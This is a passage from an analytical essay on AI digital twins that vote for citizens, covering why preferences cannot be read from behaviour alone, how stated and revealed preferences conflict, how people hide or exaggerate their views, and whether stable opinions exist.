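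Suppose Clara's preferred result is worth 1 to her and the other result −1. A delegate that votes for the incumbent has a regret of 0 if she approves of incumbents and 2, the maximum, if she disapproves. A delegate that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 in both cases, half the maximum, and no strategy can guarantee a lower average. If the delegate can assume nothing about Clara's planner, then even perfect knowledge of her behaviour gives it no better guarantee than tossing a coin.

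This doesn't affect a digital twin that only copies. If the twin's job is to vote as Clara would have voted, it votes for the incumbent whichever explanation is true. But the reasons people give for wanting a twin usually require more than copying. Clara has no time to study the candidates, so a twin that has studied them could choose better for her than she would in a hurry. To do that, it needs to know which features of her behaviour come from her aims and which come from the hurry. A twin that votes on her behalf in an unfamiliar kind of election faces a similar problem, because her approval and her habit might lead to different votes there.

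The same problem arises when someone has tampered with a voter's judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they like the product. These people may want what they buy, or the adverts may have overridden their judgement and led them to act against their own aims. Their behaviour is the same in both cases, so a twin with only records of votes cast after a misleading campaign cannot distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

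### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Few people would take the perverse Clara seriously. Scientists also face endless hypotheses that fit their data, and they set most of them aside by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, fails here.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing. Suppose the shortest program for Clara's complete policy, which covers everything she would ever do, is a million characters long. Applying the planner to the reward function in any correct pair produces that policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short extra instruction to become a program for the policy. This means no correct pair can have a program much shorter than a million characters. Each of the three degenerate pairs consists of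 the policy plus a short instruction, such as "give 1 point for whatever this policy does", so all three are close to the shortest explanation possible.

A perceptive friend might give an account of Clara that captures her real aims and weaknesses. If we put a minus sign in front of every score in that account and have the planner reverse the signs before using them, the program predicts exactly the same behaviour and is only slightly longer, but it gives Clara the opposite aims. A rule based only on program length therefore gives hardly any reason to choose the friend's account over the reversed one.

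The argument depends on the choice of programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Someone could invent a language in which the friend's account is a single character and every competing account is enormously long. They exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which the few operations their argument uses, such as reversing signs, take little code. How little they must take is a matter of intuition, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

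Even a slightly longer program can make an explanation much less probable. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra binary digit of program halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation that is 20 digits longer is about a million times less probable. Twenty digits is a tiny difference between programs of a million characters. The proof therefore does not rule out an ordinary-looking programming language in which the friend's account is much more probable than its mirror image. But another ordinary-looking language might favour the mirror image, and Clara's behaviour gives no reason to choose one language over the other. Whoever picks the language would be adding the missing assumption without having to defend it openly.

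Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, on qualitative grounds, that the friend's account is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would count against it. One of their arguments concerns anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence people's judgements. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to include the size of such effects. The policy already contains the distorted behaviour, so the conjecture holds only if marking that behaviour as distorted takes a lot more information. To argue that it does, they point out that people disagree about which choices are rational, both between and within cultures, and that some participants in one study changed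 their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. They also note that thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple recipe, which they call indicative but not a proof.

The case against Occam's razor doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the friend's account were as short as the degenerate ones, they would still be close rivals. The obvious repairs don't work either. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the habit explanation is still almost as simple as before. A rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could still satisfy the rule by using one of those pairs in half of all situations and another in the rest.

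The theorems assume almost nothing about planners, which makes them strong but also limits what they show. A planner can be any function, including one that always works against its owner. If we rule out such planners, or just treat them as improbable, behaviour again becomes evidence of what a person wants. So we may know perfectly well what Clara wants, but the result implies that we can't have learnt it from her behaviour alone. We also need what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They regard their result as a case of David Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

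An observer could also try to look inside the person. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and bets against Bob. Either she wants his money and has calculated that she will probably win, or she wants to flatter him by losing and has judged from his confidence that he holds the better cards. She makes the same bet whether she bases it on her cards or on Bob's manner. Seeing how she reached her decision would tell us which she used, provided that we also knew what the parts of the process stood for. Variable names may reveal this in a computer program, but a brain has no such labels, and none of the proposals for digital twins involve examining the brain.

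### Noise and strength of preference

A common way to allow for mistakes is to treat them as random. The choice model that gave Ana a 69% chance of choosing the bus lane works like this, and so does most inverse reinforcement learning. With the randomness written out separately, it is

probability of choosing A = 1/(1 + e^−c(u − v))

where u and v are the utilities of A and B, and c is the person's consistency. If c is close to zero, she chooses almost at random. If it is large, she nearly always picks the option she prefers.

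Suppose someone chooses A over B 73% of the time. In a logistic choice model, their consistency multiplied by the utility gap between A and B must then equal 1. A gap of 1 with a consistency of 1 fits, and describes someone with a mild preference who follows it fairly reliably. A gap of 2 with a consistency of 0.5 fits equally well, and describes someone who cares twice as much but chooses more carelessly. Observing more choices won't distinguish the two, because doubling every utility and halving the consistency leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

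For decisions that concern one person, this is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if an analyst assumes the wrong level of noise in a model of this type, the inferred reward function is wrong only in scale and still ranks every course of action correctly. But the proof requires the level of noise to be the same for all of a person's choices. If Ana is careful about transport and careless about tax, a model that assumes she is equally careful about both will understate how much she cares about tax relative to transport.

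The problem arises when a system adds up strengths of preference across people. Ana's weights of 0.3 per minute and −0.05 per space gave log-odds of 0.8 in favour of the bus lane. Her neighbour Omar has weights of 0.1 and −0.1, so for the same 6 minutes and 20 spaces his log-odds are 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4. If both have a consistency of 1, these figures are also their utility gaps, and the lane loses by 0.6. But if Ana's consistency is only 0.5, the same choices imply that her utility gap is 1.6, and the lane wins by 0.2.

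Economists often avoid this by converting everything into a common unit. Dividing a person's log-odds by her weight per minute gives the strength of her preference in minutes. Consistency scales both numbers equally, so it cancels out. In minutes, Ana's preference for the lane is worth 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and Omar's preference against it is worth 1.4/0.1 = 14, so the lane loses. In parking spaces, hers is worth 0.8/0.05 = 16 and his is still worth 14, so the lane wins. Each calculation assumes that its unit matters equally to Ana and Omar, and we can't tell from their choices whether that is true of minutes, parking spaces or neither.

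A referendum avoids the problem because it counts every vote equally and ignores intensity. Digital twins produce probabilities, which are easy to mistake for measures of how much people care. A designer who made that mistake would give less weight to people who are erratic, tired or bad at filling in questionnaires. Buterin's rule for returning doubtful questions to the person has the same ambiguity, because a probability near 50% might mean that she hardly cares, or that she cares a great deal but answers inconsistently.

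### When the model of mistakes is slightly wrong

People's errors are often systematic, so a model that treats them as random noise is wrong to some extent. Skalse and Abate study how much this matters. They suppose that the analyst has a behavioural model, which specifies how a reward function leads to behaviour, but that the person's behaviour follows a somewhat different model. They examine the three most common models in the field. The first assumes that people choose optimally, the second is the noisy-choice model, and the third adds a bonus for varied behaviour.

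If the aim is to recover the person's exact ranking of all courses of action, the noisy-choice model can be wrong only about the noise level, the third model can be wrong only about the weight on its bonus, and the optimality model can't be wrong about anything. An approximately correct ranking would be good enough for most purposes, so Skalse and Abate also measure the distance between reward functions, on a scale from 0, where two functions rank everything alike, to 1, the largest possible distance. Even by this standard, a tiny error about how much the person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, can produce a distance of around 0.5, which they describe as very large.

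An error of 0.01 in a person's discount factor can change the decision a delegate makes for them. A discount factor of 0.95 means that a benefit next year counts for 95% of the same benefit today. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.95 and she is slightly against a new drainage scheme. One reward function that fits her behaviour gives the scheme −1 point. Another gives it the same −1 point, plus a loss of 950 points now and a gain of 1,000 next year. Since 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, the loss and gain cancel, and both functions lead her to reject the scheme. If a delegate uses a discount factor of 0.96, the first function still gives −1, but the second gives −1 − 950 + 960 = 9, so a delegate using the second function approves the scheme. Ana's behaviour cannot show which function is hers.

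The example depends on very large terms that almost cancel, and perhaps few people have aims like that. The theorems describe the worst case rather than the usual one. Skalse and Abate report that most of their analysis still holds when the range of possible reward functions is restricted. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. The second finding is encouraging for anyone who hopes that studying human psychology will produce a good enough model.

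Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred aims. This holds for any continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which similar reward functions lead to similar behaviour. The proof relies on people who are close to indifferent about everything the model covers. Skalse and Abate suggest that such people may be rare, but there could be many of them if the model is trained on minor bills. If a citizen chooses one side 51% of the time, a few careless answers are enough to reverse her apparent preference.

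Discounting raises a problem even when the analyst models it correctly. Standard methods assume that people discount exponentially, so that each further year of delay reduces a benefit's weight by the same proportion. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically instead, so that the weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1 point, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30. A reward t steps away has the weight 1/(1 + t).

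Before buying the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats staying at home, which is worth 0. After buying, exercise is the next step, so its −16 is no longer discounted. The rest of the plan is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so staying at home is better. What the person does depends on how she handles this reversal. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve one buys the membership and then stays at home. A sophisticated one foresees that she won't exercise and doesn't buy it. All three have the same rewards and discounting, but an observer who assumed they planned alike would attribute different aims to them.

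Voters may well do something similar when they support a fuel tax that begins in five years and oppose it as the date approaches. To vote as such a person would without the reversals, a delegate would need to know her underlying rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited data on her behaviour can fail to identify those rewards in nearly all environments of the kind they study, where every sequence of decisions ends. For any true reward function, another produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best course of action under exponential discounting. The only exceptions are cases in which the two kinds of discounting agree about the first step.

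### Where the missing assumptions might come from

Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour therefore has to assume something about people's mistakes. These assumptions can come from several sources, some better than others.

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman drew on psychology to build particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, into their model of how people plan. They used Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in, to estimate the biases and the preferences together. As Armstrong and Mindermann recount, this work also showed why random errors are a poor substitute for specific biases. If someone gives in to the same temptation every day, a model with only random errors will count giving in as her preference. A model that allows for temptation can give a different result, but only because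 its designers have already classed giving in as a possible mistake, and it corrects only the biases they included.

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead of listing them. Their first method starts with tasks in which the experimenter knows what the person is trying to achieve. A computer uses these to learn a planner, which is a model of how aims turn into behaviour, and then applies it to tasks where the aims are unknown. The second method starts by assuming that the person is close to rational and then adjusts the planner to fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call this approach a promising first try, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties. Applying the first method to citizens would require political decisions in which somebody already knows what the voter wanted. Experimenters could pay people to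 pick the cheapest of several budgets and record their errors, but they would then have to assume that the same people make the same errors when they vote on a budget they care about.

Economists have faced this question for longer, because governments have to judge how policies affect people who make contradictory choices. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious method that is among the best-known in behavioural welfare economics, which assesses people's welfare while allowing for their biases. They distinguish the options from the conditions of the choice, such as the order in which the options appear. One option counts as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If Ana picks a bus lane over parking whichever is listed first on the form, the bus lane counts as better for her. If she chooses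 between a bus lane and a cycle path by picking whichever is listed first, the method does not rank them.

To fill such gaps, Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard choices if there is independent evidence of a mistake, for example that the person had misunderstood her options. Clara always chooses the incumbent, so they would conclude that the incumbent is better for her unless someone can show that she is confused. The method excludes the perverse Clara by a general presumption that people's choices are good for them, which behaviour cannot establish. The presumption seems sensible and fairly modest, but the method often gives no answer, and a delegate with a vote to cast would then have to abstain or ask.

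In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a more basic objection to this field. In their view, many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices. The economist's job is then to remove the distortions and find out what the inner agent wants. Infante and colleagues argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent. For example, a cafeteria customer might take the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when it isn't. Even with full information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, she may still want the cake more when she sees it first, without making any error of reasoning. Removing her mistakes would then leave her with two conflicting inclinations and no underlying ranking of cake and fruit.

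If they are right, the problem is more basic than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person has a reward function and ask whether an observer can find it. But the cafeteria customer may have no definite preference between cake and fruit, in which case any definite answer is partly a product of the method used to find it. The objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, who don't claim to uncover true preferences and would leave cake and fruit unranked. It applies to them mainly when the analyst starts to discard choices.

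The objection also doesn't apply to many ordinary corrections. If Ana believes the false rumour about ambulances or ticks the wrong box, she would admit the mistake as soon as she found out, so we can identify it without assuming an inner rational agent. A system that corrected only errors like these would be fairly safe from the objection, but it would correct much less than enthusiasts for digital twins might hope.

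The main practical reply to this argument rests on cases like these. People constantly work out what others want from imperfect behaviour, and they often agree. Leike, Krueger and colleagues start from this observation in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a plan for training AI systems on their users' feedback. They think it reasonable to expect that a machine can learn to recognise people's intentions from enough examples, since most people can learn to do so. Nobody can define exactly what makes something a picture of a cat, yet computers learned to recognise cats from labelled photographs. On this view, a twin can do without a theory of rationality if it has enough cases in which people have judged what someone was trying to do.

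Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept this. Their result applies to human observers as well as machines, so if people agree about each other's aims, they must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. A model trained on enough human judgements could learn those assumptions without anyone writing them down. It would infer roughly the same aims for Clara as her friends do, and would never produce the perverse explanation. That is probably enough for many everyday purposes.

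Politics is a harder case, because people share fewer assumptions about political mistakes. Nearly everyone agrees that a voter who ticked the wrong box made an error, but people disagree about a low-paid worker who votes against higher benefits, or a homeowner who votes to lower the value of her own house. Some attribute such votes to confusion or manipulation, and others to principle. If the training examples come from one side of that argument, the twin will treat the other side's convictions as errors to correct. If they come from both sides, the twin will be uncertain about the votes that people dispute most.

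The plan of Leike and colleagues also assumes that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it, so a user can train a system to do things she couldn't do herself. They name yes-or-no questions as an exception, and a vote on a bill is one. Deciding whether the twin's "yes" was right takes Ana as much thought as deciding how to vote. They add that the advantage returns if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than writing one. A twin that gave its reasons would therefore be easier to correct than one that only voted, but Ana would have to find the time to read them.

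Ana is the obvious person to ask which of her own choices were mistakes, but her answer is one more piece of behaviour. A planner that produced perverse votes could also produce perverse answers, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values shift even with the order of the questions. To believe her, we have to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind reasonably well. This is a much smaller assumption than a complete theory of her errors, and people make it about each other every day.

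## What people say they want

People can explain some of what their behaviour leaves unclear. Clara always votes for the incumbent. If she says she does so out of habit, and we believe her, we can drop the idea that she approves of incumbents. If Ana writes that she drives only because the bus is slow, her digital twin no longer has to infer whether she likes driving. She can also say what she wants in situations she has never faced, such as a vote on road pricing in a city that has never tried it.

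This helps only if the statement is accurate. It may be inaccurate because Ana can't put her preference into words, doesn't want anyone to know it, or expects to get more of what she wants by saying something else.

### Putting a preference into words

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show*, compared people's choices with their written instructions as guides for an AI agent that will act for them. American adults recruited online each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to make such choices on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at their choices while writing. Finally, they chose from 13 new but similar pairs, without knowing that the researchers would score the agents against these choices. Each subject's bonus depended on one lottery drawn at random from their own later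 choices or from those the agents made for them, so a careless instruction could cost them money. Ellis and Huang excluded 29 people who had written nothing informative or had pasted text in, which left 267.

For each subject they ran two agents on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The agent given the 13 choices correctly predicted 74% of the later ones, and the agent given the instruction predicted 71%. An agent given no information about the subject predicted 65%, presumably because some lotteries look better to almost everyone, so the choices added nine points and the instruction six. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same choices, predicted 75%, which suggests that the language model used most of the information in them.

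Two choices from the harder pairs were enough to match the instruction, but two from pairs in which one lottery was plainly better brought the agent only to 68%.

The reason for the three-point gap is more interesting than its size, which is less than half a question per person. Ellis and Huang had Claude write an instruction for each subject from the same 13 choices, following the guidance the subjects had received. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and the subjects' averaged 239. Agents with Claude's instructions got 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the choices themselves. Written instructions can therefore convey the information in the choices, but most subjects didn't find the right words. Not every language model writes better instructions than the subjects did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 71% when it acted on instructions it had written itself, no better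 than with the subjects' own, but 74% with Claude's.

The instructions worked worst for people whose choices depart from expected utility theory, in which a person weighs the value of each prize by its probability. Suppose someone chooses between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40, and later between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The second pair is the first with both chances cut to a quarter, so the theory implies the same choice in both. Yet many people take the certain $30 and then the 20% chance of $40. If such a person writes "play it safe", the instruction describes only her first choice. Among subjects who showed no such patterns, Ellis and Huang found no significant gap between the agents. Each additional pattern lowered the accuracy of the agent given the instruction by 4.1 points and that of the agent given the choices by 2.6.

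Subjects also said which of the two agents should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than guessing. They may have had a little skill that the sample was too small to detect, and with only 13 questions, which agent comes out ahead depends partly on luck. But 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so most were acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs. A city that let residents choose between a twin trained on their record and a twin that follows their instructions couldn't count on them to pick the more accurate one.

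Lotteries make a clean test because the experimenter knows every feature of the options, nobody else gains or loses, and the subject has no one to impress. Political questions have none of these advantages. The design also favours past choices over statements in two ways. First, the later questions closely resembled the earlier ones, so past choices were about as relevant as they could be. Ana's choices between street plans would help a twin predict her choice between other street plans but not her view on assisted dying, whereas one sentence about her religious convictions might help with that. Second, Ellis and Huang scored both agents by whether they matched what subjects went on to choose, so if someone acts against what she says, the statement is treated as the error. That seems fair enough for small bets, but in politics it would assume that choices show what people want better than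 statements do, which is the question at issue.

Writing a good instruction is probably difficult for political decisions too, since a city budget has many more features to weigh than a pair of lotteries. But people have far more practice talking about politics than describing their attitude to risk, so the gap could be smaller in politics, and the experiment can't show whether it is.

### Views that people hide

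The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for expressing a preference in public that differs from one's private preference. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes him describing the private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures". Kuran argues that people judge what is safe to say from what they hear others say, so each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for the next to speak. Most people can therefore oppose a reform in public even when most want it in private.

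The secret ballot lets people vote differently from how they talk, but a digital twin trained on their posts and petitions would vote based on what they said publicly.

Researchers try to measure hidden views with *list experiments*. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) describes one from January 2015. Half of a sample of about 1,600 Russians saw the names of three politicians and said how many they supported, but not which. The other half saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin's. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. The lists were assigned at random, so the difference of 0.81 should be due to Putin, meaning about 81% supported him. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they did. The gap was small enough to be due to chance, and Frye and colleagues concluded that his support was mostly real.

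After the invasion of Ukraine the gap looked larger. *Solid support or secret dissent* (Chapkovski and Schaub 2022) surveyed 3,000 Russians online. Asked directly, 71% supported the war, but the list experiment put support at 61%. *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (Chapkovski and Schaub 2022) describes an earlier round, in which the three ordinary items were payments to poor families, legal same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion, and the fourth was the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine. Among the more cautious half of that sample, direct support was 66% and the list estimate was 46%. Among people more willing to take risks, the two methods gave similar results. We'd expect this difference between the groups if fear were causing the gap.

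The method assumes that adding the sensitive item does not change how people count the others, and that people count the sensitive item honestly. Li (2022) calls these assumptions "no design effect" and "no liars", and thinks the second may often fail. A respondent who supports all four items or none of them reveals her view on the sensitive item through her total, so a frightened person has a reason to adjust it.

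The first assumption can fail too. Frye and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on Fidel Castro, about whom Russians have no obvious reason to lie. In March 2021, 56% expressed support for him when asked directly, but the list estimate was 34%. For Leonid Brezhnev the figures were 61% and 39%. People seem to undercount items when the list is longer. Frye and colleagues therefore lean towards thinking that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, although their list experiments alone would put him 10 to 20 points lower. Undercounting might also partly explain the ten-point gap in support for the war. The difference between cautious and bolder respondents is better evidence of concealment, since miscounting would presumably affect both groups.

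In most settings people seem to conceal their views less than one might fear. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, compared direct answers with estimates from 264 list experiments. The typical difference was below 10 percentage points, and for questions about racial and religious prejudice it was close to zero. However, people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by about 14 points. If the difference measures concealment, these results are somewhat reassuring for a designer in a settled democracy.

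But the average difference between people's stated and private views can be small because opposite differences cancel out. Some residents may secretly support a homeless shelter their neighbours oppose, while others secretly oppose one their neighbours support. Total declared support can then be accurate even though the twins of both groups would vote against those residents' private views.

List experiments can't correct those twins, because the design that protects respondents also prevents anyone from learning what a particular respondent thinks. If 71 of 100 twins support a policy and only 61 of their owners do, at least ten twins are wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. An analyst who only wants to know what the population thinks can lower the estimate by ten points. That correction is rough, but it may be good enough for this purpose. Even with 1,600 respondents, the list estimates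 of Frye and colleagues had margins of error of about nine or ten points.

Ideally, people would have no reason to hide anything from their twin. Blair and colleagues argue that someone distorts an answer only if she has an audience in mind, thinks this audience could find out or guess what she said, believes it prefers a certain answer, and expects to suffer for giving a different one. Buterin's private model and Hidalgo's user-controlled data store both address the second condition. They would have to convince people as well as be secure, because Ana may still hold back if she thinks her employer could see her instructions, even if it can't. Neither helps with posts she wrote for her employer to see.

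### Withholding and overstating

Even with perfect privacy, a person who knows that her representative will bargain or vote alongside others has to consider how its output will affect the result. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model this as a game between two people. Each has a preferred point on a line, such as an amount of money to spend. Each has an AI representative, which starts from a guess about what people in general want and learns from whatever its owner reveals:

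representative's expected position = λ × owner's preference + (1 − λ) × initial guess

The weight λ is 0 if the owner reveals nothing and 1 if she reveals everything. The joint decision is the average of the two positions. Each person tries to minimise the squared distance between the decision and her own preference, plus a penalty for revealing. The penalty depends on factors such as how hard the system is to use and how much she minds losing privacy.

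Suppose Ana and Omar are setting a budget for bus lanes and both representatives start from a guess of 5 million. As in the simulations that Chen and colleagues run, let λ equal the share a that a person reveals, and let the cost be −ln(1 − a). Ana wants 8 million. She gains by revealing a little more until the benefit no longer exceeds the extra cost, which happens when

3 × (8 − decision) = 1/(1 − a)

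If Omar wants 2 million, the situation is symmetrical and the decision is 5 million. The left side is then 9, so a is 8/9. Both people reveal most of what they want, and their representatives ask for about 7.7 and 2.3 million. The average is what the two people would have settled on in person.

If Omar also wants 8 million, each can leave some of the explaining to the other. The decision is now 5 + 3a, and the equation gives a = 2/3. Both representatives ask for 7 million, so the budget is 7 million, although both people wanted 8. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, people with opposed preferences reveal more than people who differ from the initial guess by the same amounts but in the same direction.

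The arrangement can still be worthwhile. If a person loses one unit when her target is missed by 1 million, this agreeing pair is better off overall with representatives as long as each of them would lose more than about 2.1 units by attending in person.

Chen and colleagues also prove that nobody reveals everything, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that the burden on a person rises without limit as they approach full disclosure. The incentive to let others explain seems more robust, and it should be much stronger in a city than between two people. Ana's representative makes up half of a two-person average but only a hundred-thousandth of an average over 100,000 residents, so she has almost no reason to spend an evening correcting it. People who share an unusual view would then rely on one another to explain it, and their representatives would all drift towards the model's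 initial guess.

In this game people can withhold information but can't lie. If they could lie, averaging would reward exaggeration. Suppose the representatives repeat exactly what their owners tell them, Ana wants 6 million, Omar wants 2 million, and the budget can be anything from 0 to 10 million. If both are honest, the budget is 4 million. If Ana claims to want 10 million, the average rises to 6 million, which is exactly what she wants. Omar's best reply is to claim he wants 0, which brings the budget down to 5 million. Neither can then gain by changing their claim. Ana has moved the budget 1 million in her direction, and anyone who reads the instructions will learn very little about what either of them wants.

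The city can remove the temptation to exaggerate by taking the middle figure instead of the average. If a third resident wants 3 million, the budget is then 3 million whether Ana asks for 6 or for 10. Exaggeration is also useless in a simple majority vote between yes and no, the use Hidalgo had in mind, but it becomes useful again if the system gives more weight to people who seem to care more. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that with three or more options, every voting rule that leaves nothing to chance, apart from dictatorship, sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting.

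In one respect, twins encourage honesty more than ballots do. A tactical vote affects one election, but an instruction to a twin also shapes its other decisions. Suppose Ana exaggerates and tells her twin that she wants 10 million for bus lanes. If the next ballot asks whether to raise spending from 6 million to 9 million, the twin will vote yes against her wishes. The more different decisions a twin handles, the more an exaggeration harms the twin's owner. Ana could avoid this by writing a separate instruction for each decision, but that would take about as much effort as voting herself.

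### Local shops and online orders

Suppose Omar often says, with seeming sincerity, that he wants local shops to survive, but he buys nearly everything online. The city is voting on a levy on home deliveries that would pay for lower rents on the high street. His digital twin has data on both his statements and his purchases.

The twin could follow Omar's statement and vote yes. This assumes that his purchases are lapses, caused by habit or by a website that makes ordering too easy, and that he isn't just saying what his neighbours like to hear. Or the twin could follow his behaviour and vote no, on the theory that his spending is better evidence than his words of how much he values the shops. This assumes that his purchases are considered decisions and that they bear on the question in the vote.

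A person's purchases may not show whether he wants a policy. Suppose Omar shops online but says he supports a levy on online shopping to keep local shops open. Buying online saves him 200 euros a year, and having shops nearby is worth 300 euros a year to him. His own custom raises the chance that they survive by one percentage point, which is worth 3 euros to him, so he is right to buy online. If the levy applies to everyone and saves the shops, it costs him 200 euros and brings him 300, so he is also right to support it. His purchases show what he does given how everybody else shops, while his statement shows which rule he would like for everybody, himself included. A digital twin that relied on his purchases would vote against what he wants. This is only one possible explanation, though. Omar would say and buy the same things if the shops were worth 50 euros to him and he liked to sound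 public-spirited.

Language models already resolve such conflicts one way or the other. In the lottery experiment, the agent given the choices and the agent given the instruction made different predictions in about a quarter of cases. When Ellis and Huang gave a single agent both kinds of information, Claude followed the instruction in 67% of the conflicting cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. They link this difference to how the two companies train their models. A citizen who picks a model for her twin is therefore also choosing, probably without knowing it, how often the twin follows what she says rather than what she does.

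Predictions about lotteries can be scored against the subject's next choice, but no such test exists for Omar. If he places another online order, someone who trusts behaviour will see it as confirmation, while someone who trusts statements will see it as another lapse. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when behaviour and statements diverge because of temptation or the wish to look good.

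The twin could also show Omar the conflict and prompt him again, this time to say whether he would accept higher delivery prices if everyone else had to pay them too. This seems the best of the three rules, because he knows things about his reasons that appear in neither record. But it assumes that his second answer is closer to the truth than his first, and he might back the levy only because seeing the conflict has made him embarrassed about his shopping. His answer could also depend on the wording, or he may have had no settled view until he was prompted. Answering also takes up attention that the twin was meant to save. If political questions produced conflicts as often as the lotteries did, Omar would have to answer about 50 of these questions for every 200 bills.

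## Whether there is a stable preference to find

Omar may have had no settled view of the delivery levy until someone asked him about it. The third premise of the case for delegation is that citizens usually do have stable preferences, which a model can learn in one month and act on in another.

Suppose a resident called Dina lives near a car park where the city plans to build 200 flats. On 1 March she tells her digital twin that she supports the plan, and on 31 March that she opposes it. She may have opposed the flats all along and misread the first question. She may never have thought about them and made up an answer each time. She may have read the plans, talked to her neighbours and changed her mind. Or someone, possibly the company that runs her twin, may have filled her news feed with stories about traffic until she turned against the flats.

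The right vote depends on why Dina's two answers differ, which the twin's record doesn't show. If Dina misread the first question or thought the matter over, the twin should vote no. If she made up both answers, it should probably leave the vote to her. If someone manipulated her, there is a case for voting yes, as she wanted before the manipulation.

Asking again helps with simple misreporting. Suppose Dina has a firm view and misreports it one time in ten. A supporter and an opponent are equally likely to answer yes and then no (0.9 × 0.1 in both cases). If her third answer is no, the three answers are nine times as probable from an opponent (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081) as from a supporter (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009). But they would be even more probable if she had changed her mind or a campaign had persuaded her.

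### Opinions made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers do not reflect real opinions. He used interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure would be the same if 30% of people had fixed views and the rest answered at random, because half of the other 70% would repeat their answer by luck.

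If people produced this pattern by slowly changing their minds, answers four years apart should agree less than answers two years apart. On one question, about whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, they agreed almost equally. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on this question and everyone else answered more or less at random. He later called such answers "non-attitudes".

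John Zaller gave a less bleak account in 1992. In his view, most people hold a mixture of considerations, or reasons for leaning one way or the other, many of which conflict. When asked a question, they answer according to the balance of whichever considerations come to mind. Suppose Dina has ten considerations about the flats, six in favour and four against. If she thinks of three at random and goes with the majority, she says yes two-thirds of the time. Her answers on two separate days will differ 44% of the time, even though her considerations have not changed.

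Now suppose a leaflet about traffic comes through her door. She learns nothing new from it, but traffic is now always one of the three things she thinks of. She says yes only if the other two both favour the flats. The probability of that is 42%, so she will now probably say no, where before she would probably have said yes.

On Zaller's account, a twin can still learn the balance of Dina's considerations. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a pattern that is harder to accommodate. In experiments published in 1971, people chose between two bets and also put a price on each. In a well-known pair of this kind, the safer bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The riskier bet gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier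 one.

One common explanation is that people focus on the chance of winning when they choose between bets and on the size of the prize when they name a price in dollars. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the result away but reproduced it. Slovic and Lichtenstein came to think that people often construct a preference while answering rather than report one they already have.

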